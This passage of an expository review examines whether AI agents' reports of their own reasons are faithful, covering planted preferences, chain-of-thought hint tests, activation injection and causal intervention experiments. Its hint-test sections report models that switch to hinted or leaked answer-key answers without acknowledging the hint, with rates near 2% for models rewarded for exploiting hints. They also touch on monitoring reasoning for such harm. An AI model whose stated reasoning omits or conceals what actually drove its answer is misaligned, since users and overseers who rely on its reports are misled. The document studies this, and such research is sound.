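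To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for mistakes the model makes after the true concept values replace its own. He tested the idea on the bird task with only 22 labeled concepts. One model also had 500 unlabeled numbers through which information could leak.

| | Leaky model with the penalty | Model with minimal leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73% | 48% |
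| Accuracy of the concept registers (50 = guessing, 100 = perfect) | 93.7 | 93.9 |

He also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two low-leakage models that differed only in their random seeds (4.5). Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. So the leaky model appears to use the labeled concepts in much the same way as the other model, and it responds well when a person corrects them.

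This is a good argument for building such models, but a weaker one for trusting their reports. On at least 25% of the test photographs, the leaky model was right and the other model was wrong. The unlabeled numbers probably account for much of this difference, but a report that lists only labeled concepts leaves them out. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much the unlabeled numbers matter, because 500 small influences can add up to more than five large ones.

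Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to conflate explaining how a model works with explaining how the world works, which Rudin separates. If a model uses only 22 yes-or-no concepts, those concepts may not explain why a bird is a sparrow, but they can still completely explain why the model answered "sparrow".

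Other researchers have tried to remove leakage instead. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by randomly swapping concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The labels then carry no information about the image, so accurate predictions would reveal a leak. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one, while an existing design that learns concepts without human labels leaked strongly. These tests used complete concept labels, so they do not show what happens when important concepts are missing.

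A low leakage score is not enough to make a report faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more the registers revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from the concepts in its registers, so a report that named those registers would fail the reading test.

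### Degrees of faithfulness

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar view in 2020. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so critics can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. If one such input is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method will fail. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

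Suppose the robot reports "battery" 1,000 times. In 700 of those decisions the value table favored "go" or "wait", and in 300 it favored "recharge". All the reports pass the reading test, but only 70% pass the difference test. They pass the difference test every time the table favored another action and fail every time it favored "recharge", so separate results for the two groups are more informative than the average. If a builder publishes "70% faithful", readers can't interpret the figure without knowing the test and the mix of situations.

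The same paper advises against asking people to rate whether an explanation is faithful. People who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanation seems.

### Why the agent acted and why the register held that value

A faithful report explains an action by a register's value, but it doesn't explain how training produced that value. Sandis, a philosopher of action, similarly distinguishes what a person took to be a reason from why they took it to be one, which may involve their upbringing or a past trauma.

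*How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* (Eva, Ried and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in which both parts are easy to see. The agent receives one of 27 objects, identified only by a number, and predicts the result of an experiment on it. Each decision passes through one of nine internal nodes, which have no meaning at the start. Every connection begins with a weight of 1, and the agent follows a connection with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the connections available at that step. A correct prediction adds to the weights along the path the agent used.

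If rewards add 8 to the weight of one of an object's nine connections, the chance of following it rises from 1/9 to 9/17, or 53%. After training, the researchers could interpret groups of nodes as the possible values of properties they had not told the agent about, such as mass or electric charge.

The current weights explain why the agent probably went through a particular node. Past rewards explain the weights, but nobody can recover those rewards from the weights alone. If we ignore the gradual forgetting that the researchers built in, one reward of 8 and eight rewards of 1 produce the same weight. An investigator needs the training record, or has to train the agent again under changed conditions.

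People often mix up the two explanations by saying that an agent acted "to get the reward". After training, the delivery robot's program doesn't read the reward when it chooses an action. Changing the reward at that point wouldn't change any of its actions, so a report of "reward" would fail both the reading and difference tests. The reward is part of the explanation of how the value table got its numbers.

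On the icy hill, the report "value" was faithful. But the robot had never tried driving on that hill, so a reader might wrongly infer from the report that it had learned that driving was best there.

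## Experiments on agents that report their own reasons

Unlike the delivery robot, a language model has no branch label to compare its report with, so researchers introduce a known influence on the model. They train it to weigh options in a certain way, put a hint in its prompt, or alter the numbers inside its network. They can then check whether the model's report mentions that influence.

### Planted preferences

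Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. The options differed in the same five attributes every time, and the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

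$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, and $x_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area and 90 for ceiling height, and the condos are otherwise equal. A large condo with low ceilings (0.9 and 0.3) scores −36 + 27 = −9. A smaller one with higher ceilings (0.5 and 0.6) scores −20 + 54 = 34, so Macbeth chooses the smaller one.

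The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. The researchers then compared choices with reports in three steps:

1. They had each model make 50 new choices per character and used regression to find the weights that best explained them. These learned weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
2. In separate conversations, they asked the model to consider a choice and report how heavily it weighed each attribute, without revealing its decision. They averaged ten such reports per character.
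3. They correlated the reported weights with the learned weights. Using the planted weights instead would have penalized a model for correctly reporting a preference it had learned imperfectly.

They also trained the models to report the weights. They showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Correlation of reports with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
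|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody planted, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody planted, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common. For GPT-4o, this share rose from 29% to 55% with training in reporting. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in estimating the learned weights, since 50 choices can't determine five weights exactly.

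The last two rows concern 100 new characters and new kinds of choice, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers had planted no weights for these, but they could estimate the models' own weights from their choices. Training in reporting improved the models' reports on these choices too, so the models had learned more than the answers for particular characters. But all the tests involved weighing attributes, so they don't show whether the training would improve reports about other kinds of decision.

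### Ways to report weights without observing them

A model might report its weights accurately without observing how it decides. It could infer them from its earlier choices, but Plunkett and colleagues prevented this by asking for choices and reports in separate conversations. It could also guess them using common sense, but that is useless for the planted preferences because their weights were random. The original models' near-zero correlations confirm this.

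Common sense is harder to rule out as the source of a model's reports when nobody planted the preferences it describes. A model's general idea of Jean Valjean could shape both its choice of cereal and its account of that choice. The natural control is to have a different model guess the first model's preference weights. If the guesses are just as accurate, the first model could have produced its reports without special knowledge of its own workings.

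A dispute about temperature, the setting that determines how randomly a model picks its words, shows why this control matters. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model correctly identified its own temperature after writing a sentence, but later work found that its answer depended on the sentence's style rather than the actual setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) points out that a third party could make the same judgment.

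Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge of one's own mind that outsiders lack. The evidence that language models have it is mixed, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one study, a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models trained to explain the same target, even when the other models were more capable.

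Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out the possibility that training a model to choose high ceilings for Macbeth also taught it the separate fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings. The model's report would then be accurate because the same training produced both the report and the choices, not because the report depends on whatever drives the choices. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They recommend changing an internal state in a way that could plausibly produce a correct report only through that state. For Macbeth, an experimenter could alter only the part of the network that drives the choice. If the choices change and the report stays the same, the report comes from a separately stored description.

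In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for such a link. They repeated the experiment with five models from the open Qwen3 family and tracked the largest of the five, which has 32 billion parameters, as it trained on choices alone.

| Training steps | Choices against planted weights | Reports against choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
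| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model's good choices are therefore not evidence that it can accurately report how it made them.

The researchers next trained small add-ons to the early and late versions of the large model, each for one new character, and kept 32 pairs with a clear contrast in faithfulness. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured performance on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same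 share of the add-on's effect.

This is good evidence that the faithful models' choices and reports draw on some of the same stored information. It doesn't show that a model monitors its own decision process, since the model might look up "Macbeth likes high ceilings" for both tasks. That may still be enough for a builder who wants true reports, because changing the stored preference would then change both the choices and the reports. The test can't yet certify a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlap and some faithful models scored low.

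### Planted hints

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People often read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether that account is accurate by giving models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer always came first. The models then favored the first answer to new questions, but their reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

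Later studies plant a more explicit hint and follow a standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints came to use them more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

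Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026, with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint only reordered the options and seldom changed a model's answer. The other five kinds added text to the prompt and changed answers 10,276 times, about once for every three hinted questions.

Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

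| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| A tag in the prompt gives this as the answer key | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

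The models' rates also varied widely:

| Model | Claude as judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
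| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. Much of the disagreement comes from what each method counts as an acknowledgment. Suppose a model writes that a professor favors B, works through the question, and chooses B. The word search counts this, but a judge deciding whether the reasoning depended on the professor may not. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so we can't tell which is more accurate.

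DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 75% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young used more explicit hints and judged responses differently, and the provider may have updated the model. An acknowledgment rate therefore depends on the whole test setup as well as the model. Model size didn't explain why rates differed between models.

Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint's content. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model that alternates between two answers can switch after any small change to the prompt. Reasoning that didn't attribute the switch to the hint would then be accurate. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how often this happens.

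For agents, where the hint comes from matters too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compared cues in a user's message with cues in the result of a tool call. It measured how often a model followed a cue without saying so:

$$\text{unmentioned use} = \text{share of cues followed} \times (1 - \text{share of those mentioned})$$

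An agent that follows half of the cues and mentions 80% of the ones it follows scores 10% for unmentioned use. An agent that follows a tenth of the cues and mentions none gets the same score, although its reports are much worse. In all 15 models, unmentioned use was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues in tool results than for cues in user messages. A test that puts every cue in the user's message could therefore make an agent that reads web pages and databases look more open than it is. GPT-OSS, which ranked second in Young's study by Claude's judgment, often followed these cues and seldom said so.

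### Omission and concealment

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count an incomplete report as an unfaithful one. A network combines many influences, and a few sentences of reasoning can't list them all. A report may leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the process correctly.

To test this, they sampled many answers to each hinted question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ reports would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance rose to almost 90% at $k = 16$ for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. With hints in tags or visual marks, sampling more reports made little difference for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the professor hint probably shaped the reasoning every time, and that many reports left it out.

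The rising curve is weak evidence for that. If each report has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 reports mentions it is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. If the chance per report is 0.5%, the result is only 8%. Different chances per report could therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat ones, whatever the reason for the omissions. The language model that judged the reports was also poor at detecting mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

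Another of their experiments supports the objection better. They took reasoning that a model had written under a hint's influence but that didn't mention the hint, and gave that reasoning back to the model without the hint. The hinted answer often became more likely. So the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence to the answer and wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

The best reply to the objection is that these tests count only cases in which the answer switched to the hinted one, and don't require a report to list every influence. If the hint caused the switch, it passes the difference test. A report that justifies B from the facts of the question and omits the professor leads readers to believe that the model chose B because of those facts. Readers who relied on the report would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

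Even so, an omission doesn't show that the model was hiding something. Young found words related to the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for an explanation. Whatever the cause, if the final answer omits the hint, a user who sees only that answer won't learn of it.

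How much an omission matters also depends on what the reader needs. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and its experiments suggest that it might. A monitor looking for theft of an answer key doesn't need to know about every professor. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Such a model would be fairly easy to monitor for that kind of harm, but its reasoning would be a poor guide to why it gives its ordinary answers.

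### Planted internal states

A model can notice a hint by reading its prompt. To test whether a model can report something that isn't in the text, researchers change its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "bread" and subtracted their average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept.

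Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the numbers for one concept to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and did so before the injected word appeared in its answer. Without the last condition, the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

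With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, so by the $3/n$ rule its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. In some failed trials, the concept affected the answer but the model didn't recognize it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm.

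To test whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's essay suggested that the injection might instead make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and that claiming to detect a thought lets it do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

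Researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text.

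| Model and condition | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, with the right concept | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, raw text predictor | 40–42% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, assistant | 11% | 0% |
| The same assistant, with its tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 7% |
| Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | not given |
| Qwen 32B, after reading that AI introspection is possible | 40% | 0.6 points higher than before |
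| A model that takes images | 31–33%, with the right concept | 3 of 972 |

The raw text predictor shows why detection rates mean nothing without false alarms. It reported a thought about as often when there was none.

The assistant's low rate is misleading for a different reason: training that teaches a model to refuse requests may also teach it to deny having any thoughts. Removing that tendency raised detection from 11% to 64%. The Qwen model's internal activity also showed clear signs of detection while its answers denied it. An agent's report that nothing unusual influenced it may therefore be a habit from training.

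Training can also improve these reports. In the Gemma study, adding one trained set of numbers to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts the training hadn't used, without increasing false alarms. However, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) caution in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such training may give a model a special mechanism for this task instead of revealing a general ability.

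Noticing an injection is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently apples. Qwen3-VL-8B, an image model, reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3%. An agent like this could warn that something had affected it, but its explanation of the cause would be close to worthless.

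Singh and colleagues question whether models can even detect that a thought has been injected. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected a thought, so a model that reports an injection may have detected only that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both shown Lindsey's result, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injection.

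A simple program could behave the same way. Suppose the delivery robot prints "register altered" whenever its hazard estimate jumps by more than 0.5 in one step. This rule would detect many cases of tampering, but the robot would also print the message when a child ran into the road. The message would still depend on the register in that case, but the stated cause would be wrong.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. But Lindsey found that Claude could name an injected word while correctly copying out an unrelated sentence, so it kept the word separate from the sentence to some degree.

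In another experiment, which comes closer to testing reports about decisions, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer as if Claude had written it, then asked Claude whether it had meant to write the word. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional and explain it. The report therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as a faithful report should, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word.

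### How people compare

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people, too, often can't identify what influenced their behavior. One of their studies was close to a hint test, with position as the hint. Shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favored the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

People do better when they report how they weigh attributes. Plunkett and colleagues cite a best result of about 0.80 for the correlation between people's reported and actual weights, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for their trained models. The studies used different tasks, so we can't conclude that the models are nearly as good as people, but the results suggest that both can report some kinds of influence much better than others. An accurate report may also rest on general knowledge. Morris and Plunkett give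 the example of someone who once read a book about a mental shortcut and correctly guesses that it misled them.

### What planted causes show about other causes

Suppose a language model screens loan applications, and the applicant's surname decides one case in ten. If the model mentions the surname in 70% of those cases and never mentions it otherwise, a report that leaves it out reduces the chance that the surname decided the case from 10% to

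$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 3\%$$

If the model mentions it in only 36% of those cases, the chance is still about 7%. These two mention rates are roughly Young's overall rate and the rate for the earlier-answer hint, but the study doesn't show which, if either, applies to surnames.

Researchers plant causes that people can easily put into words, and hint tests keep only the cases in which the answer switched, so planted causes aren't a random sample of the causes that affect a model's decisions. An ordinary decision may depend on hundreds of small influences, some of which have no name. Importance weighting can't correct a 70% acknowledgment rate for hints, as it can a failure rate, because nobody knows how often each kind of cause occurs in use.

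If a model leaves out even one planted hint that changed its answer, the claim that it always reports what decided its answers is false. Reporting every planted hint would support that claim only for causes of a similar kind. Training a model on planted causes makes it harder to judge how well its reports support the claim, since it may learn to mention the sort of hint that researchers plant. Zaman and Srivastava raise this doubt about a method that trains models to admit exploiting flaws in their rewards, because its test cases closely resembled the training cases.

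A builder who suspects a particular cause can introduce it deliberately. For example, the builder could send the loan model the same application under different surnames to see whether the surname changes the decision, then check the model's reported reasons in the cases where it does. Like a unit test, this method can only detect causes that someone has thought to test.

Contradictory answers can reveal a problem even when no one has guessed its cause. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them in models' answers to ordinary questions, with no planted hints. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a sensible argument each time. At least one answer is wrong. If this happens across many pairs of questions, something the model's reasoning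 never mentions is probably biasing it toward yes. The study found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful. The test would not detect a consistent bias, such as always overestimating the length of the same river.

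## Experiments that change the reported variable

The hint experiments start from a known influence and check whether the report mentions it. A tester can also work in the other direction, by taking the variable that a report names and checking whether it controls the action. The experiment has five steps:

1. Record a decision, including the inputs, internal variables, action and report.
2. Rerun it unchanged to confirm that the agent makes the same choice.
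3. Change the reported variable to a value that should lead to a different action, hold everything else fixed, and run the decision again.
4. Go back to the recorded state and change something that shouldn't matter.
5. Compare how often each change altered the action.

In the earlier case where the delivery robot's battery was at 15 and "go" had the highest value, setting the register to 80 made the robot drive. Changing the customer's name on the parcel would make no difference. With the exploration flag off, one rerun for each change is enough.

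A language-model agent needs more reruns because its choices vary between runs. If it acts differently in 75% of reruns after a change to the reported variable and in 20% after an irrelevant change, the effect is the difference, 55 percentage points. With 20 reruns of each kind, the margin of error is about 26 points, and with 200 of each it is about 8.

The tester should also predict the new action. If the robot waited after its battery register went up to 80, the register would affect its action, but not in the way the report implies.

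### Explaining a simulated pilot's decisions

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an early system that built its explanations from such experiments. Debrief answered questions about the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run of the pilot's program, so a list of them would have been a poor explanation. Debrief instead stored what had changed in the pilot's situation at each decision.

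When a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief restores the situation and reruns the pilot's decision program, disconnected from the flight simulator. If the program makes the same choice, Debrief removes one fact at a time and runs the program again. A fact was critical if the pilot chooses something else without it. Explaining the weapons decision took seven altered runs. Two showed that the approaching aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered, such as that it was known to be hostile. Debrief could also report that the pilot might have flown closer in slightly different circumstances.

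The unaltered rerun matters because Debrief saved each situation only after the pilot had chosen, as in the robot's late log, and by then the action might already have changed the situation. If the pilot didn't make the same choice in the rerun, Debrief recalled the previous situation and looked for a combination of the two situations in which the pilot made the original choice.

Debrief could miss a reason that depends on something being absent. If a pilot fires because no friendly aircraft is nearby, there may be no stored fact to remove. Developers can avoid this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown".

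Johnson reports that US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot. Their approval shows only that the explanations were plausible. Debrief's method is better evidence that they were faithful, because it labeled a fact critical only if removing that fact changed the decision.

### An agent that followed the floor

Watching an agent succeed can suggest the wrong reason for its success. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two agents to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. The floor was either grass or sand. In agent A's training mazes, the pill was always on the left with one type of floor and always on the right with the other. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and pill position.

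The researchers then tested both agents in mazes with the original pairing, and again after changing the pill's position or the floor independently.

| Situation | A goes left | B goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairing, pill on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Tester sets the pill's position to left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Tester sets the floor to the type paired with left | 99.6% | 51.5% |

Agent A was following the floor, although in the original mazes both agents seemed to go to the pill. After the researchers broke the link between floor and pill, the floor indicated the pill's location only about half the time, so agent A found the pill about half the time. If agent A had reported that it went left because the pill was there, every run in the original mazes would have supported the report.

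Moving the pill shows that the report is wrong, but not what the agent used instead. To find that out, someone has to suspect the floor and test it. Déletang and colleagues chose mazes in which the floor was an obvious candidate, and they warn that the real cause may be much harder to guess in other settings.

Another of their experiments shows that the variable controlling an action may be outside the agent. A floor tile at the start of a corridor told the agent which way to turn at the end. Two agents turned correctly in at least 97% of runs, although one of them had no internal memory. The researchers suspected that this agent walked along one wall or the other, depending on the tile, and later turned toward that wall. They tested this by pushing each agent to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with memory still turned the correct way in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory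 did so in 11% of runs with one type of tile and 0.4% with the other. A report of "I remembered the tile" would have been false for the second agent, because it relied on its position in the corridor instead of a memory of the tile.

### A variable with a threshold

Sanyal's food-sharing agent is useful for testing this kind of experiment because its design is known. Sanyal calculated that, in the one-step task, the agent switches from eating its food to passing it at a coupling weight of about 0.91.

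A tester who raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 would see no change in the action, so testing values across the whole range is worthwhile.

Sanyal also disabled parts of the agent. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed in an incorrect value for the partner's energy. A sham edit that left the coupling intact made no difference. The result with the incorrect value shows that the agent needed the partner's actual energy level, not just an extra number in the calculation.

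The effect also depended on the situation. In a longer task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the partner at the other. It helped at every tested weight from 0.25 up when living and moving used little energy, but never when they used more, even at a weight of 1. An experiment run only with the higher energy use would have missed the coupling's influence.

Sanyal wrote the controller by hand, so these experiments confirmed a known design. They are better evidence about the method than about agents whose inner workings nobody knows.

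### Causal state binding

Jia applied the method to language-model agents with readable fields for reasons, memories and constraints. Jia calls an action "bound" to a field if it changes when the decisive information changes and stays the same when irrelevant information changes.

The model had to answer with one of six codes: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or invalid. Jia set the correct answers before running the model and left them out of the prompt.

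| Change to the situation | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive reason now favors B | A | B |
| An earlier commitment conflicts with the choice | A | recall the commitment |
| A hard constraint rules out the choice | A | veto |
| A long-term commitment supports the choice | A | A |
| An irrelevant cue appears | A | A |

The score for each kind of change subtracts needless changes from correct answers:

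$$B = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{relevant change}) - P(\text{changed answer} \mid \text{irrelevant change})$$

Without the subtraction, a model that always answered B would get a perfect score when the reason favored B. It would also answer B after every irrelevant cue, so the subtraction reduces its score to 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always answered A would also score 0 on this test, but it would get a perfect score on the test with a supporting commitment, where the right answer never changes. A high score on that test therefore doesn't show that the commitment controlled the answer.

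Jia scored 57,816 answers to prompts from seven collections. The table gives average scores for the full agent and for versions with one component removed.

| Version | Reason | Earlier commitment | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Reason component removed | −0.04 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Constraint component removed | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.01 |

Each removal eliminated the matching score and left the other two almost unchanged. If removal had only confused the model, all three scores should have fallen. However, the prompt also included a rule about the removed components, so the model may have ignored the reason partly because it was following that rule, not only because it lacked the information.

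In a separate experiment, Jia removed the decisive field from the prompts for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, but kept the rest of the context and the list of actions. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. Even with six possible answers, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so without the field the model must have strongly favored wrong answers, perhaps by falling back on a default.

A milder removal, tested on four models, lowered accuracy by only 0.041 on average. Jia attributes the difference to how completely each version removed the decisive information. A tester who ran only the milder version might have concluded that the field hardly mattered.

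### Fields that contained the answer

Jia also tested whether the decisive field is sufficient by itself. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max, answered 1,440 prompts in all.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Only the decisive field | 100% | 100% |
| Only the usual mix of actions | 21% | 21% |
| Only the surface context | 3% | 3% |
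| A decisive field from another event | 1% | 2% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because every decisive field in this test named the right action and the model only had to copy the code. One example stated that the evidence "selects ACT_B". Jia acknowledges this and says the experiment tests whether the model follows a visible field, not hidden reasoning.

The result may be useful to a builder who wants to know whether an agent obeys a field containing "veto", as these models did. But it doesn't show that a model can read several facts, work out what they imply and act on the conclusion. A harder test would give the model the facts without naming the action.

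The last row also shows a risk, since an action can depend just as strongly on a field that is wrong. Given a field from the wrong event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 96% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53%. Jia added a program that checks which event a field belongs to before accepting the action, and this reduced both figures to 3%.

Another of Jia's measures rates how well an agent's reported reasons, memories and constraints match its action. Agents that wrote these fields after choosing an action scored exactly zero. But the scoring program penalized fields for being written afterwards, so the zeros may reflect that rule rather than anything the agents did.

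The binding score did help predict success on a more practical task, in which six models read 300 bug reports and named the files that needed changing. A statistical model that used factors such as the agent's confidence and the length of its explanation ranked a random success above a random failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the binding score raised this to 93.5%. A low score could therefore be used to flag an answer that may be wrong, but even a high score doesn't establish that the agent's stated reasons are true.

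### Reversing a step of reasoning

Altering a model's written reasoning has given very different results. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a GPT-4o agent answer questions with step-by-step reasoning, then reversed the logic of the first step and let the agent continue from there. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the new answer's similarity to the original from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 minus that similarity. An answer counts as a violation if its similarity stays above a threshold after a sufficiently strong edit.

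| Subject | Similarity of answers | Faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, but the agent still gave nearly the same answer (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer.

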